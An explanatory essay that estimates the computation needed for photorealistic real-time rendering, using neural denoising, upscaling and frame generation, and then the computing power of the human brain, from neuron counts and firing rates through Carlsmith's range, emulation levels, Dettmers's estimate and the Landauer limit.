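The most realistic games use path tracing, a form of ray tracing in which the program bounces each path off surfaces in random directions and adds up the light it finds. One random path gives a poor estimate of a pixel's brightness, so the program averages several. The random error, which appears as grain, shrinks only with the square root of the number of paths, so halving it takes four times the computation. A picture made with a thousand paths per pixel has about 1/32 as much grain as one made with a single path.

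Film studios can wait for a smooth picture, but games trace only a few paths per pixel and then use a denoiser, a program that estimates the smooth picture from the resulting grainy one. Nvidia's denoiser is a neural network that replaces hand-tuned ones.

Another network does upscaling, which turns a low-resolution frame into a high-resolution one using earlier frames and information about how things are moving. A third network makes whole extra frames. In 2022, Nvidia's software could make one frame between each pair the game rendered. The 2025 version can make three, and its main network runs only once for all three.

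Suppose a game traces frames of 1920 × 1080 pixels, upscales them to 3840 × 2160, and adds three generated frames after each one. Upscaling means that the game traces a quarter as many pixels as the screen shows in that frame, and only one frame in four is traced at all:

1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, or about 6% of the displayed pixels

The networks fill in the other 94%. At 240 frames a second, the screen displays about 2 billion pixels a second, close to the 2.3 billion of Sweeney's 2012 screen, but the game traces only 124 million of them. At its full rated speed, an RTX 5090 could do about 840,000 FLOP of general arithmetic for each traced pixel, compared with 53,000 if it had to trace them all. Sweeney's 2012 estimate came to 2.2 million FLOP per pixel. The card therefore has 2% of the total speed he estimated, but can do more than a third of the arithmetic he estimated for each pixel it traces.

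The generated frames don't make the game respond faster, though. The network makes them from the rendered frames on either side, so it has to wait for the later rendered frame, and the generated frames can't show the effect of anything the player has done since then. In the example, the motion looks like 240 frames a second, but the game responds to the player as it would at 60, or slightly slower, so counting all 240 frames overstates the card's performance.

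By Deering's figures, gaze tracking cuts the number of pixels about 15-fold when the picture fills the view. It would save much less on an ordinary monitor than in a headset, because a monitor covers only the middle of the view, where people see relatively well.

Programmers also save a great deal of computation without neural networks. Sweeney told the Lex Fridman Podcast that calculating how light interacts with every strand of hair would be easy to program but "a billion times too slow", so games approximate the overall effect. Epic's lighting software works out large shadows, such as those of buildings, from the scene itself. For small details, such as the shadows in a patch of dirt, it uses only the pixels already on the screen and their distances from the viewer. Sweeney recalled that when he first heard of this trick, he thought it was clever but wouldn't work. The small shadows are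 inaccurate, but he says they look perfectly good.

Two companies with a commercial interest in the answer disagree about how much quality these shortcuts lose. Nvidia, which sells graphics cards, claims that its upscaled and generated pictures often match full rendering. Darwesh Singh, who runs a company developing a rival graphics chip, told ACM SIGGRAPH that neural approximations are "really lossy" and that his chip could do the real calculation faster.

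Sweeney is an expert judging by eye, and he wants to sell software. Game Developer quotes him as saying that rendering final-quality, photorealistic pixels in real time had "just become possible". He was describing a demonstration in which Epic's software added computer-generated cars to live video. That is easier than drawing a whole scene, because the camera supplied everything except the cars. McGuigan's test would be better evidence than any of these opinions.

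### Letting a network draw the scene

Neural networks are also replacing parts of the rendering code itself. For what Nvidia calls neural shaders, a programmer trains a small network to approximate how a complicated material reflects light, instead of writing out the formula. In one of Nvidia's demonstrations, neural shaders and related compression cut the memory needed for the materials of a lantern and some fabric from 1,110 to 333 megabytes.

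Another network estimates light that has bounced many times. The program follows each path for a single bounce, then uses the network to estimate how much light the rest of the path would have brought. The network learns while the game is running, from a small number of paths in the player's current scene.

Nvidia's software first draws a simple face in the usual way, and a neural network then makes it look more natural. The network has learned from thousands of pictures of the same face from different angles, in different lighting and with different expressions. This training is slow, but it happens before the game starts. Nvidia says that film studios can already render convincing faces, but that each image takes them orders of magnitude longer than a game can allow.

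An interactive world model goes further and uses no geometry. It is a neural network, trained on video, that produces each frame directly from the recent frames and the player's latest action. It has no triangles to count or light paths to trace, so neither Deering's method nor Sweeney's can estimate how much computation it needs. That depends on the size of the network and how often it runs. On an RTX 5090, a network that drew 3840 × 2160 pixels 60 times a second could use at most 3.4 million 4-bit operations per pixel, not counting skipped multiplications. This is more operations than Sweeney allowed in 2012, but they are much less precise, and nobody can work out from the number alone how good the picture would be. The network also has to keep a room the same when the player turns round and looks again, which a conventional game does automatically because it stores the room.

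In January 2026, an interviewer asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether the RTX 5090 would remain the high point of conventional rendering. He replied that neural rendering was the way to truly photorealistic worlds (Sims, 2026, *Nvidia RTX 60 GPUs might not arrive until 2027*). That view suits his company, whose chips are improving much faster at matrix arithmetic than at general arithmetic. If he is right, a forecast based on general arithmetic, such as the 2040 date above, could be badly wrong.

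### Blinn's law

In the 1980s Jim Blinn, a computer graphics researcher, proposed that "as technology advances, rendering time remains constant". He observed that animators who get a faster computer usually make their scenes more complicated, or calculate the lighting more carefully, until each frame takes as long as it did before.

A game that reaches the quality of a ten-year-old film will still look worse than a new film, because studios have used faster computers to make better pictures. Fredric Servant, an engineering director at the software company Autodesk, told ACM SIGGRAPH that Nvidia had said a test scene from his team had the most complex and computationally demanding shading of any it had received. Servant said that real film scenes were even more demanding, with artists' adjustments and difficult effects such as light scattering through hair.

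In games, the time for each frame is fixed, so the law applies to what goes into the picture. Readers of PC Perspective's *Visual Computing Still Decades from Computational Apex* (2012) immediately began adding to Sweeney's target. One wanted three side-by-side screens at Sweeney's resolution, 90 frames a second, and a separate image for each eye. That would multiply the pixels per second by 7.5 and, with the same computation per pixel, raise the requirement from 5,000 TFLOPS to about 37,500. The reader also wanted a forest where every leaf flutters separately and an army of thousands of different characters is fighting.

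Jon Peddie, who wrote the ACM SIGGRAPH article, once asked Blinn whether his law had a limit. Blinn said that of course it did, "but you and I won't find it".

Human eyesight limits how many pixels and frames are useful, so those parts of the estimate can't grow forever. There is no similar limit on how much a designer may want to put in the scene. But faster computers and better methods bring any fixed goal steadily closer, such as rendering a particular empty building so that viewers can't tell it from the real one. Blinn's law explains why people keep moving on to harder goals, and it isn't evidence that the earlier ones were out of reach.

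### People who respond

Sweeney has always treated simulating people as a separate problem. In 2009 he pointed out that games animated a face with tens of controls, although a real body has thousands of moving parts and viewers notice tiny errors. He said programmers would not know how to simulate a person's behaviour even with infinitely fast computers. He compared this to speech recognition, which he thought had improved only slightly in a decade while computing power grew several hundredfold.

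He explained the problem more fully in 2016. Even with a flawless recording of an actor's movements, a game character would seem wrong, because its eyes wouldn't follow you and its expression wouldn't change in response to what you do, as a real person's would. To make the character respond convincingly, he argued, a computer would have to simulate human intelligence and emotion, and "if you gave us an infinitely fast computer, we still don't have the algorithm". He thought this was many decades away.

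His argument applies only when the viewer can interact with the person on screen, as in a game or in McGuigan's test. A photograph or film of a person is photorealistic even though it doesn't respond to the viewer.

Since then, conversational AI has supplied much of what Sweeney said was missing. Language models can answer whatever a player says, in character and without a scripted reply, and neural networks have made speech recognition routine. Programmers achieved this by training networks on large amounts of human writing and speech, without first working out how the brain does these things, which Sweeney had assumed would be necessary. By 2024 he had revised his view, and told ACM SIGGRAPH that AI trained on records of human interaction might close the remaining gap to realism, "possibly even by the end of the decade".

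A convincing virtual person also needs more than good conversation. Sweeney told the Lex Fridman Podcast that when a computer generates a character's voice, the software also has to move the whole face, not just the lips, to fit what the character means. Dozens of systems have to work together to produce a face, and viewers immediately notice if any one of them is wrong. He sounded less hopeful in that interview, saying that his field was 30 years into a project that would probably take 50. He was talking about complete photorealism with full control over everything, which may explain some of the difference.

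He also wasn't sure how much computation simulating a convincing person would take, and guessed in 2024 that the graphics cards of the time might be enough. None of his earlier figures included this computation. Nvidia has designed its latest chips to run neural networks for speech, animation and behaviour alongside the graphics, so generating a character's replies now takes up time on the card that could otherwise go to rendering.

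## How is a figure for the brain built from neuron counts?

Most published figures for the brain's computing power come from counting the signals that cross its synapses and assigning each signal a certain amount of arithmetic. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method, because it starts from the brain's working parts and not from the tasks a person can do. The calculation is a single multiplication:

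neurons × synapses per neuron × spikes per second × FLOP per spike arriving at a synapse = FLOP/s

Multiplying the first two factors gives the total number of synapses. Each spike reaches all of a neuron's outgoing synapses, so multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate gives the number of times per second that a spike arrives at a synapse in the brain. The last factor is the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to reproduce the effect of one arrival.

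AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey by a group that studies the future of AI, lists estimates made by various methods, ranging from 1e12 to 1e28 FLOP/s. Those that use the simplest form of the formula range from about 1e12 to 1e17. Very little of the disagreement comes from the number of neurons.

### Neurons

For years, textbooks said that the brain has 100 billion neurons without saying who had counted them. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) describes an informal 2007 survey of senior neuroscientists. Most believed the number was already known, but none could cite a study that had measured it.

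Her group then measured it with a method called the isotropic fractionator. According to *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, researchers dissolve the tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei are left, floating in liquid. They shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, count those in small samples under a microscope, and check what fraction contain NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of nearly all neurons. Each neuron has one nucleus, so they can use the samples to estimate the number of neurons in the whole brain. A few kinds of neuron lack NeuN and are not counted, but they are too rare to change the total much.

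Four men's brains had an average of 86 billion neurons. About 69 billion were in the cerebellum, which weighed 154 grams, and 16 billion were in the cortex, which weighed 1,233 grams. A gram of cerebellum therefore has about 35 times as many neurons as a gram of cortex. The rest of the brain had only about a billion neurons. Other sources give lower figures for the cerebellum, such as the "over 50 billion" in *Small but Mighty*, but in those sources too it has more neurons than the cortex.

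In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) argued that four brains are too few to justify the figure of 86 billion neurons. He worked out the four individual counts from the published averages and range, and they ran from 79 to 95 billion. With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is 73 to 99 billion. He found only one other study of the whole brain, in which a different group used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84. Their average was 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion, and all five counts were lower than any of the four men's.

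Nobody knows why the two studies disagree. The men's brains were heavier, and scaling up the women's average in proportion to brain weight would raise it to 79 billion. But among the women, heavier brains did not have more neurons. The women were also older, although researchers now think healthy people lose few cortical neurons with age. The disagreement may come from differences in how the two laboratories prepared the tissue.

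Researchers can check the neuron count for the cortex with stereology, a method of counting cells under a microscope in systematically chosen samples of intact tissue. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that counts from four Danish brains were consistent with the fractionator's results outside the cerebellum. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies of the cortex. Their averages were 10, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and counts for individuals ranged from 7 to 32 billion.

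The cortical count is uncertain by a factor of about two, and the whole-brain count by a factor of 1.6, from the lowest to the highest end of Goriely's two intervals. Using the old figure of 100 billion neurons instead of 86 billion raises the estimate by 16%, which hardly matters when the other inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

### Synapses

Synapses are harder to count than neurons. They are 200 to 500 billionths of a metre across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them, and they begin to decay soon after death. The usual figure of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron comes from a standard neuroscience textbook, as does Carlsmith's total of 1e14 to 1e15. Most of the other estimates he found were in that range.

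Some estimates start from an assumed number of synapses. The nanotechnology writer Robert Freitas (1996) assumed 1e13, and the chip designer Carver Mead (1990) assumed 1e16. Mead multiplied his figure by ten spikes a second but gave the result as 1e16 instead of 1e17.

### Firing rates

The formula needs an average firing rate across all the neurons in the brain and over time, including the many that are almost inactive at any given moment. Neurons can fire very fast for a short time, but their top speed is a poor guide to this average. Carlsmith cites an experiment on slices of human cortex in which some cells fired at an average of 338 spikes a second, but he found that neurons in living brains usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times a second.

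Even ordinary recordings can give too high an average firing rate, because an electrode detects a neuron by its spikes and researchers can easily miss one that stays quiet during the experiment. By one estimate that Carlsmith cites, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* uses recordings from cells in the auditory cortex that fire about 25 times a second in the background and at least 150 times a second in response to a tone, but it notes that such recordings mostly come from large cells that fire a lot.

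We can estimate neurons' average firing rate from the brain's energy use, without recording every cell. When a neuron spikes, charged atoms flow through its outer membrane, and the neuron has to pump them back. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. *Sensory Adaptation in the Whisker-Mediated Tactile System* reports that one spike uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, citing work by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie. We know roughly how much energy the brain uses, so we can subtract what it needs for other purposes, then divide the rest by the energy per spike and by the number of neurons.

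Lennie (2003) used energy consumption to estimate that neurons in the human cortex average 0.16 spikes a second. When he chose every input to make the estimated energy per spike as low as possible, he still got only 0.94. He calculated that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* makes a similar rough calculation for the entire brain and gets about 1 spike a second per neuron.

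The amount of energy a spike uses is also uncertain. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* uses rodent data in which the spike itself takes about 119 million molecules of ATP, and its effects on the receiving neurons take about two and a half times that. The total is roughly 400 million, or a sixth of Lennie's figure. If a spike used that little energy in the human cortex, Lennie's average would rise from 0.16 to about 1 spike a second, which is still far below 100.

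Carlsmith used 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. The experts he consulted tended to use 1 to 10, but he gave more weight to the energy argument. That seems to me the right method, because the energy argument does not depend on which cells an electrode happens to detect.

 If the true average were 10, the top of his range would be ten times higher.

### The arithmetic for one spike

In the simplest model, a spike arriving at a synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, called the synaptic weight. A computer can reproduce that with one addition, or one FLOP. It doesn't need to multiply the input by the weight first, as programs that imitate neurons often do, because a spike either arrives or doesn't, so the input is always one or zero.

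The numbers don't have to be very precise. One study that Carlsmith cites found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. He guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate, so it is fair to compare the brain figure with a chip's 8-bit rating.

In a real synapse, the effect of a spike builds up and fades over some milliseconds, because the channels the spike opens in the receiving neuron take time to close again. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar (2010) allowed 40 FLOP per spike to follow this change over 20 milliseconds. Two of Carlsmith's experts thought modelers could summarize this change with little computation or leave it out.

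Synapses are also unreliable. The chance that a spike releases any chemical signal at a given release site varies from less than 10% to more than 90%. Modeling this randomness should take little computation if the randomness follows a simple pattern, as Christiano expected. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thought it was still an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in more complicated ways.

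Carlsmith set his upper figure at 100 FLOP per spike, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for anything he had missed. Unlike the firing rate, this factor can't be measured directly, because it depends on which details of a synapse matter for thinking, and neuroscientists don't know that yet.

### Carlsmith's range

Multiplying all the low figures together, and then all the high ones, gives:

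Low: 1e14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 1e13 FLOP/s

High: 1e15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 1e17 FLOP/s

The highest estimate is 10,000 times the lowest. The number of synapses and the firing rate each contribute a factor of 10, and the arithmetic per spike contributes a factor of 100. The estimate reaches either extreme only if all three values are at the same end of their ranges. Middle values of about 3e14 synapses, 0.3 spikes a second and 10 FLOP per spike give about 1e15 FLOP per second.

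This multiplication covers only what happens at synapses. A computer would also have to work out when each neuron fires and how synapses change during learning, and the computation needed for that depends on how much of a neuron's inner workings a model has to include. Carlsmith thought it plausible that 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s would cover all three.

Carlsmith judged that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and he put the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These probabilities are his own judgments after weighing several methods, and he didn't calculate them from the formula. He trained as a philosopher, and he warned that the experts he spoke to may have favored low estimates more than neuroscientists in general do.

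The limit of 1e21 comes from the minimum energy needed to erase information. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3e-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7e21 bits a second. An ideal computer with the same power supply, erasing 8 bits for each 8-bit operation, could do about 1e21 operations a second.

That doesn't prove that 1e21 FLOP/s is enough, because a system can in principle do complicated computations while erasing very few bits. But most of the experts Carlsmith asked thought that matching the brain would take fewer FLOP/s than the number of bits the brain erases each second, probably by several orders of magnitude. Brain tissue is warm, wet and noisy, so it would be surprising if it worked anywhere near the physical limit.

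### The same formula with other inputs

Carlsmith also collected the inputs earlier writers used. Besides Freitas and Sarpeshkar, these writers include the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989), the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), the inventor Ray Kurzweil (1999) and the physicist Max Tegmark (2017). Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the computation needed to simulate a brain in small time steps. The table first lists figures based on one operation per spike or update, so that the inputs are comparable, and then lists the published figures.

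| Source | Synapses | Spikes or updates per second | Operations per second, at one each | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 1e14 | 0.1 | 1e13 | 1e13 |
| Freitas | 1e13 | 10 | 1e14 | 1e12 |
| Tegmark | 1e15 | 1 | 1e15 | 1e15 |
| Carlsmith, high | 1e15 | 1 | 1e15 | 1e17 |
| Sarpeshkar | 2.4e14 | 5 | 1.2e15 | 6e16 |
| Merkle | 1e15 | 10 | 1e16 | 1e16 |
| Kurzweil | 1e14 | 200 | 2e16 | 2e16 |
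| Bostrom | 5e14 | 100 | 5e16 | 1e17 |
| Every synapse, each millisecond | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1,000 | 1e17 to 1e18 | 1e18 (Sandberg and Bostrom) |

Freitas's published figure is so low because he counted each spike as one bit and every 64 bits as one operation. Bostrom counted 5 bits per spike and rounded down.

Kurzweil started with 1e11 neurons and 1,000 connections each, which gives 1e14 synapses, the same as Carlsmith's low figure. Both count one operation each time a spike reaches a synapse. They differ only in the firing rate. Kurzweil used 200 spikes a second and Carlsmith's low estimate uses 0.1, which makes Kurzweil's answer 2,000 times higher. If computing power doubled every year, computers would reach Kurzweil's figure 11 years after Carlsmith's.

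In a later book, Kurzweil (2005) explained that a connection takes about five milliseconds to reset, so it can work at most 200 times a second. His figure is therefore an upper limit, and 200 is much too high as an estimate of what the brain actually does. On Lennie's figures, a brain whose neurons averaged 200 spikes a second would use more than ten times as much energy as the whole body.

A better reason to use a large number is that some simulations recalculate every synapse at every step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With one-millisecond steps, such a simulation updates each synapse 1,000 times a second. If each synapse receives an average of one spike a second, 99.9% of those updates have no spike to process. Carlsmith treated this waste as an engineering problem, like a neural network's multiplications by zero, and counted no computation for idle synapses. One large brain simulation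 already updates its neurons at every step but its synapses only when a spike arrives.

So 1e17 or 1e18 FLOP/s may be a fair budget for running a particular simulation on a particular machine, even if far less arithmetic would be enough. Carlsmith also noticed that Sandberg and Bostrom's 1e18 doesn't match the method they used elsewhere, which gives 1e19 for 1e15 parts at 10 FLOP each per step and 1,000 steps a second.

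### Why neurons are a poor unit

The formula starts with the number of neurons, but most of the arithmetic happens at synapses, and some neurons have thousands of times as many synapses as others. The difference is most extreme in the cerebellum. Nearly all of its 69 billion neurons are granule cells, tiny cells with only about five input synapses each, or about 0.35 trillion in all. The cerebellum also has some 15 million Purkinje cells, large neurons that each receive 10,000 to 100,000 inputs, which adds 0.15 to 1.5 trillion synapses. The total is roughly 0.5 to 2 trillion.

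Sarpeshkar estimated that the cortex has 240 trillion synapses. The cerebellum has about four fifths of the brain's neurons but, if he is right, less than 1% of its synapses. Even if cortical neurons had only 1,000 synapses each, the cerebellum's share of synapses would be about a tenth. Leaving out the cerebellum therefore cuts an estimate based on neurons to about a fifth but makes almost no difference to one based on synapses.

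This also shows that an average number of synapses per neuron can mislead. Multiplying the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each gives 69 to 690 trillion synapses, far more than the cerebellum has. The average works for the whole brain only because cortical neurons have so many. Sarpeshkar's 240 trillion synapses come to 15,000 per neuron when divided among cortical neurons alone, but only 2,800 when divided among all the neurons in the brain.

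Kurzweil's 2005 estimate has the same problem. Researchers at the University of Texas had simulated a piece of cerebellum with 10,000 neurons, which took about 1e8 calculations a second, or 10,000 per neuron. Kurzweil multiplied that by 1e11 neurons and got 1e15 for the whole brain. But on the figures above, a typical cerebellar neuron has between 7 and 27 input synapses, and a cortical neuron has about 15,000. If the simulated piece had the usual mix of cells and the computation needed is proportional to the number of synapses, the same simulation implies 1e17 to 3e17 calculations a second, at least a hundred times Kurzweil's answer.

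## How much of a neuron's working must be computed?

Estimates that multiply synapses by spikes treat a neuron as little more than an adding device. They count between 1 and 100 FLOP for each arriving spike and leave out most of what happens inside the cell. Real neurons also have channels that open and close, branches that produce small spikes of their own, and chemistry that changes over minutes and hours. Estimates for reproducing those details on a computer use the same number of neurons and range from 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s.

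### Levels of emulation

The three best-known figures come from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a one-to-one computer model of its parts. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scale of eleven levels of detail that John Fiala introduced at a workshop. Levels 1 to 3 cover whole regions, or the average activity of groups of neurons, and level 11 covers quantum interactions within and between molecules.

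In an informal poll, most people at the workshop thought an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, which track the states and positions of protein complexes. AI Impacts (2015) lists the computing power that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for levels 4, 5 and 6. The last column of the table shows each estimate divided by 86 billion neurons.

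| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s, whole brain | FLOP/s per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking network | When each neuron fires, and the changing state of its synapses | 1e18 | 1.2e7 |
| 5, electrophysiology | Also ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages across the cell | 1e22 | 1.2e11 |
| 6, metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals in each part of the cell | 1e25 | 1.2e14 |

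Level 4 is close to the simulations in the previous section that update every synapse each millisecond. Level 5 replaces the neuron's single voltage with a separate voltage for each of many small compartments. The model must repeatedly compute these voltages and the currents between compartments, which raises the total 10,000-fold. Level 6 also tracks the chemistry in every compartment, which adds another factor of 1,000. Based on its rated speed for general arithmetic, one RTX 5090 graphics card could run about 9 million neurons at level 4, 900 at level 5, and slightly less than one at level 6.

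The gap between the level 4 and level 6 figures is very large, even for forecasting, where a rough estimate is usually enough. If computing power doubled every year, computers would reach the level 6 figure 23 years after the level 4 figure.

A more detailed simulation takes more computing power but requires less understanding of the brain. Someone who simulates a piece of brain in enough physical detail doesn't need to know what it is for, since the right behaviour should emerge from the parts. The designer of a simpler model has to know which details are safe to leave out.

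A simulation can leave out details only if the brain has what the roadmap calls scale separation, meaning that its larger-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the particulars at smaller scales. A computer's logic has this property, because a bit is 0 or 1 whatever the exact currents in the transistors. Turbulent fluids lack it, so predicting the large swirls means simulating the small ones too. Nobody at the workshop could say at what scale this separation occurs in the brain, or prove that it occurs at all. The roadmap also says that the first emulations may need more detail than later ones, because people won't yet know what they can leave out. The higher figures therefore allow for uncertainty about which details matter. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, reports that a group is preparing a heavily revised roadmap.

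### Copying a brain and matching it

Carlsmith asked only how much computation is enough to do the same tasks as the brain, by any method, but an emulation has to do more. At the level of success that the roadmap calls individual brain emulation, it should keep most of one particular brain's memories and skills, and its activity should resemble that brain's more than any other's.

Simulating how a brain does a task can take many orders of magnitude more computation than the task itself. Carlsmith points out that multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head takes a great many spikes, although the task needs one FLOP. A level 5 model of someone doing the multiplication would use about 1e22 FLOP every second until they finished. Even emulators of old computers leave out unneeded detail. They reproduce what the processor does to the stored bits and ignore the electronics, and where only the answer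 to a calculation matters, they can let the new machine do the calculation directly.

So 1e22 or 1e25 FLOP/s may be a reasonable amount to allow for copying a brain that nobody understands. Neither figure is evidence that thinking as well as a person takes that much arithmetic. That would require an argument that the extra detail contributes something human-level cognition needs, and that no program could provide it with less computation.

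### Dettmers's 1e21

Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, made such an argument in a 2015 blog post. He estimated the brain's computation at 1e21 FLOP/s or more, and concluded that runaway progress in AI was unlikely this century. His main complaint about Kurzweil's estimate was that it ignored dendrites, the branching fibres that receive most of a neuron's inputs. If enough charge builds up in one branch, the branch can produce its own spike, which opens channels nearby and strengthens the signals in neighbouring branches.

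Dettmers compared this with a convolutional network, a kind of image-recognition program that passes small filters over its input and often keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. He therefore modelled each neuron as a small convolutional network. Its filters cover the branches of each dendrite, the dendrites of each cell, and the last few moments of activity. He chose five moments because people take roughly 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video. His calculation comes to:

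86 billion neurons × 200 cycles per second × (10,000 synapses × 5 moments) × (5 branches × 50 dendrites × 5 moments) = 1.075e21 FLOP/s

Some of the figures in Dettmers's estimate look far too high. The 200 cycles are rounds of receiving input and firing, but the brain's energy supply suggests that neurons average about one spike a second or less. The estimate also assumes 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 860 trillion in all, while Dettmers's own list of reference numbers gives about 10 trillion. He also says that 50 billion of the neurons are the small granule cells of the cerebellum, which have around 15 inputs each.

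Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2021 that the calculation also has the wrong form. Multiplying synapses by branches counts a separate operation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, but most synapses are nowhere near any given branch. A program could instead compute each synapse's effect on its own branch, then combine a summary of each branch's activity. The amount of computation would then depend on the sum of the two numbers, 10,250, rather than their product, 2.5 million.

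Byrnes objected to Dettmers's two factors of five for the same reason. Dettmers pairs each of the last five moments at the synapse with each of the last five at the branch, which makes 25 combinations. A simulation would normally store the cell's present state and update it at each step, so the stored state already reflects the past. Finally, most synapses have received no spike in the last few hundred milliseconds and need hardly any computation, which reduces the total by perhaps another factor of ten.

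Altogether, he thought the figure was about 50,000 times too high. He asked readers not to treat 1e21 divided by 50,000 as his estimate, because he was arguing only that Dettmers had not established a minimum. He seems clearly right about that. His program would still model the dendrites and would skip only combinations that have no physical counterpart.

Evolution built brains from cells, under pressure to save energy but not to reduce the FLOP needed to simulate them. Dettmers argued that brains use so much energy that evolution would have favoured efficient ones, and he thought it arrogant to expect to manage with less computation when we don't even know how brains learn. But a computer can need a lot of arithmetic to imitate a process that takes a cell very little energy. A dendrite, for example, adds up thousands of currents simply because charge flows along it. The cell may also be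 doing this for reasons unrelated to the task.

### Training a network to imitate a neuron

A more direct way to measure a neuron's complexity is to train an artificial network to predict its output and see how large the network has to be. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) did this for a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. Carlsmith noticed that networks trained to predict the output of neurons, or of detailed neuron models, tend to need a lot of computation. He thought this might reflect complexity that simpler models miss, or that the networks might just be larger than necessary.

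The whole-brain estimate of 1e21 FLOP/s assumes that each of the brain's 86 billion neurons needs such a network, running at about 1e10 FLOP/s. But most of those neurons are granule cells with only a handful of inputs, and there is no reason to give them a network designed for a large cortical cell. Counting only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex cuts the total to about a fifth. A successful network also shows only that its size is sufficient. Unless researchers have tried hard to shrink it, its size is weak evidence of how much computation the neuron requires.

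Predicting a neuron's spikes is also a stricter test than matching what the brain can do. Two people can recognise the same face even though their neurons fire at different times, so a program might get some spikes wrong and still recognise faces just as well.

### Slower signals and learning

Dettmers called his figure a lower bound because it left out much of the biology, including signals between proteins, changes in which genes are active, and glia, the brain cells that are not neurons. All of these affect how the brain works, but Carlsmith thought they probably don't add much to an estimate that already covers every spike.

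His main reason is that most of these signals are slow, rare or imprecise compared with spikes. Neurons release neuropeptides, for instance, larger molecules that drift through the space between cells and act on whole groups of them. One study he cites estimates that a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of these molecules. A computer could update such a signal far less often than it updates a synapse. Dettmers himself describes the gene and protein machinery as suited to demands that change over minutes to hours.

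Glia are harder to dismiss. Astrocytes, the star-shaped glia that wrap around synapses, can respond to a neuron within about 120 milliseconds, and in zebrafish they appear to add up evidence that the animal's current behaviour isn't working. But the brain has only about one glial cell per neuron, not the ten once believed, and many astrocyte responses take seconds. Carlsmith acknowledges that slow processes could still require a lot of computation if they were numerous and complicated enough.

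Carlsmith regarded learning as one of the largest uncertainties. Several experts were comfortable with allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for learning per spike arriving at a synapse, about the same as for the signal itself, which would leave his range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s intact. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued for basing the estimate on changes in ion channels throughout the cell, not just at synapses, which would give a higher figure. A learning rule that had to update every synapse each millisecond would also raise the estimate, to at least 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith replied that being unable to rule out a computationally demanding rule is no reason to make it one's best guess.

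### The energy ceiling

The previous section's ceiling of about 1e21 FLOP/s comes from physics, so it doesn't depend on knowing which parts of a neuron matter. When a computer erases a bit, the memory cell ends up in the same state whether it held a 0 or a 1 before. That reduces the number of states the computer could be in, and since total entropy can't fall, the entropy of the surroundings has to rise. By Landauer's principle, the least heat this can release is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At the brain's temperature of 310 kelvins:

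1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.69 = about 3e-21 joules per bit

Dividing the brain's 20 watts by this gives the limit of 7e21 erasures a second. Other estimates of its power go as low as 10 watts, and perhaps 25% to 40% of the energy goes to upkeep rather than signals, but adjustments of that size barely matter here.

The ceiling of 1e21 FLOP/s is based only on the 8 bits lost when an operation combines two 8-bit numbers into one. Practical circuits also erase intermediate results. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient existing design for an 8-bit multiplier erases 512 bits per multiplication, which would lower the ceiling to 1e19 FLOP/s.

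Those figures describe an ideal computer with the brain's power supply. They are an upper limit on the computation needed to match the brain only if each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and one FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters in that operation. Neither condition follows from Landauer's principle. A computer can avoid erasures, for example by keeping one of the inputs to a multiplication so that the step can be reversed. Christiano thought that if evolution had found useful reversible mechanisms, brains might have relied on them from the start.

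The physicists Jess Riedel and Jared Kaplan both expected the two assumptions to hold. Riedel argued that perception consists largely of throwing information away. For example, trillions of photons reach the eye, but you only need to know whether to dodge the rock to the left or the right. Kaplan expected roughly one erasure per operation, because computing systems seldom do many complicated things with a bit before discarding it.

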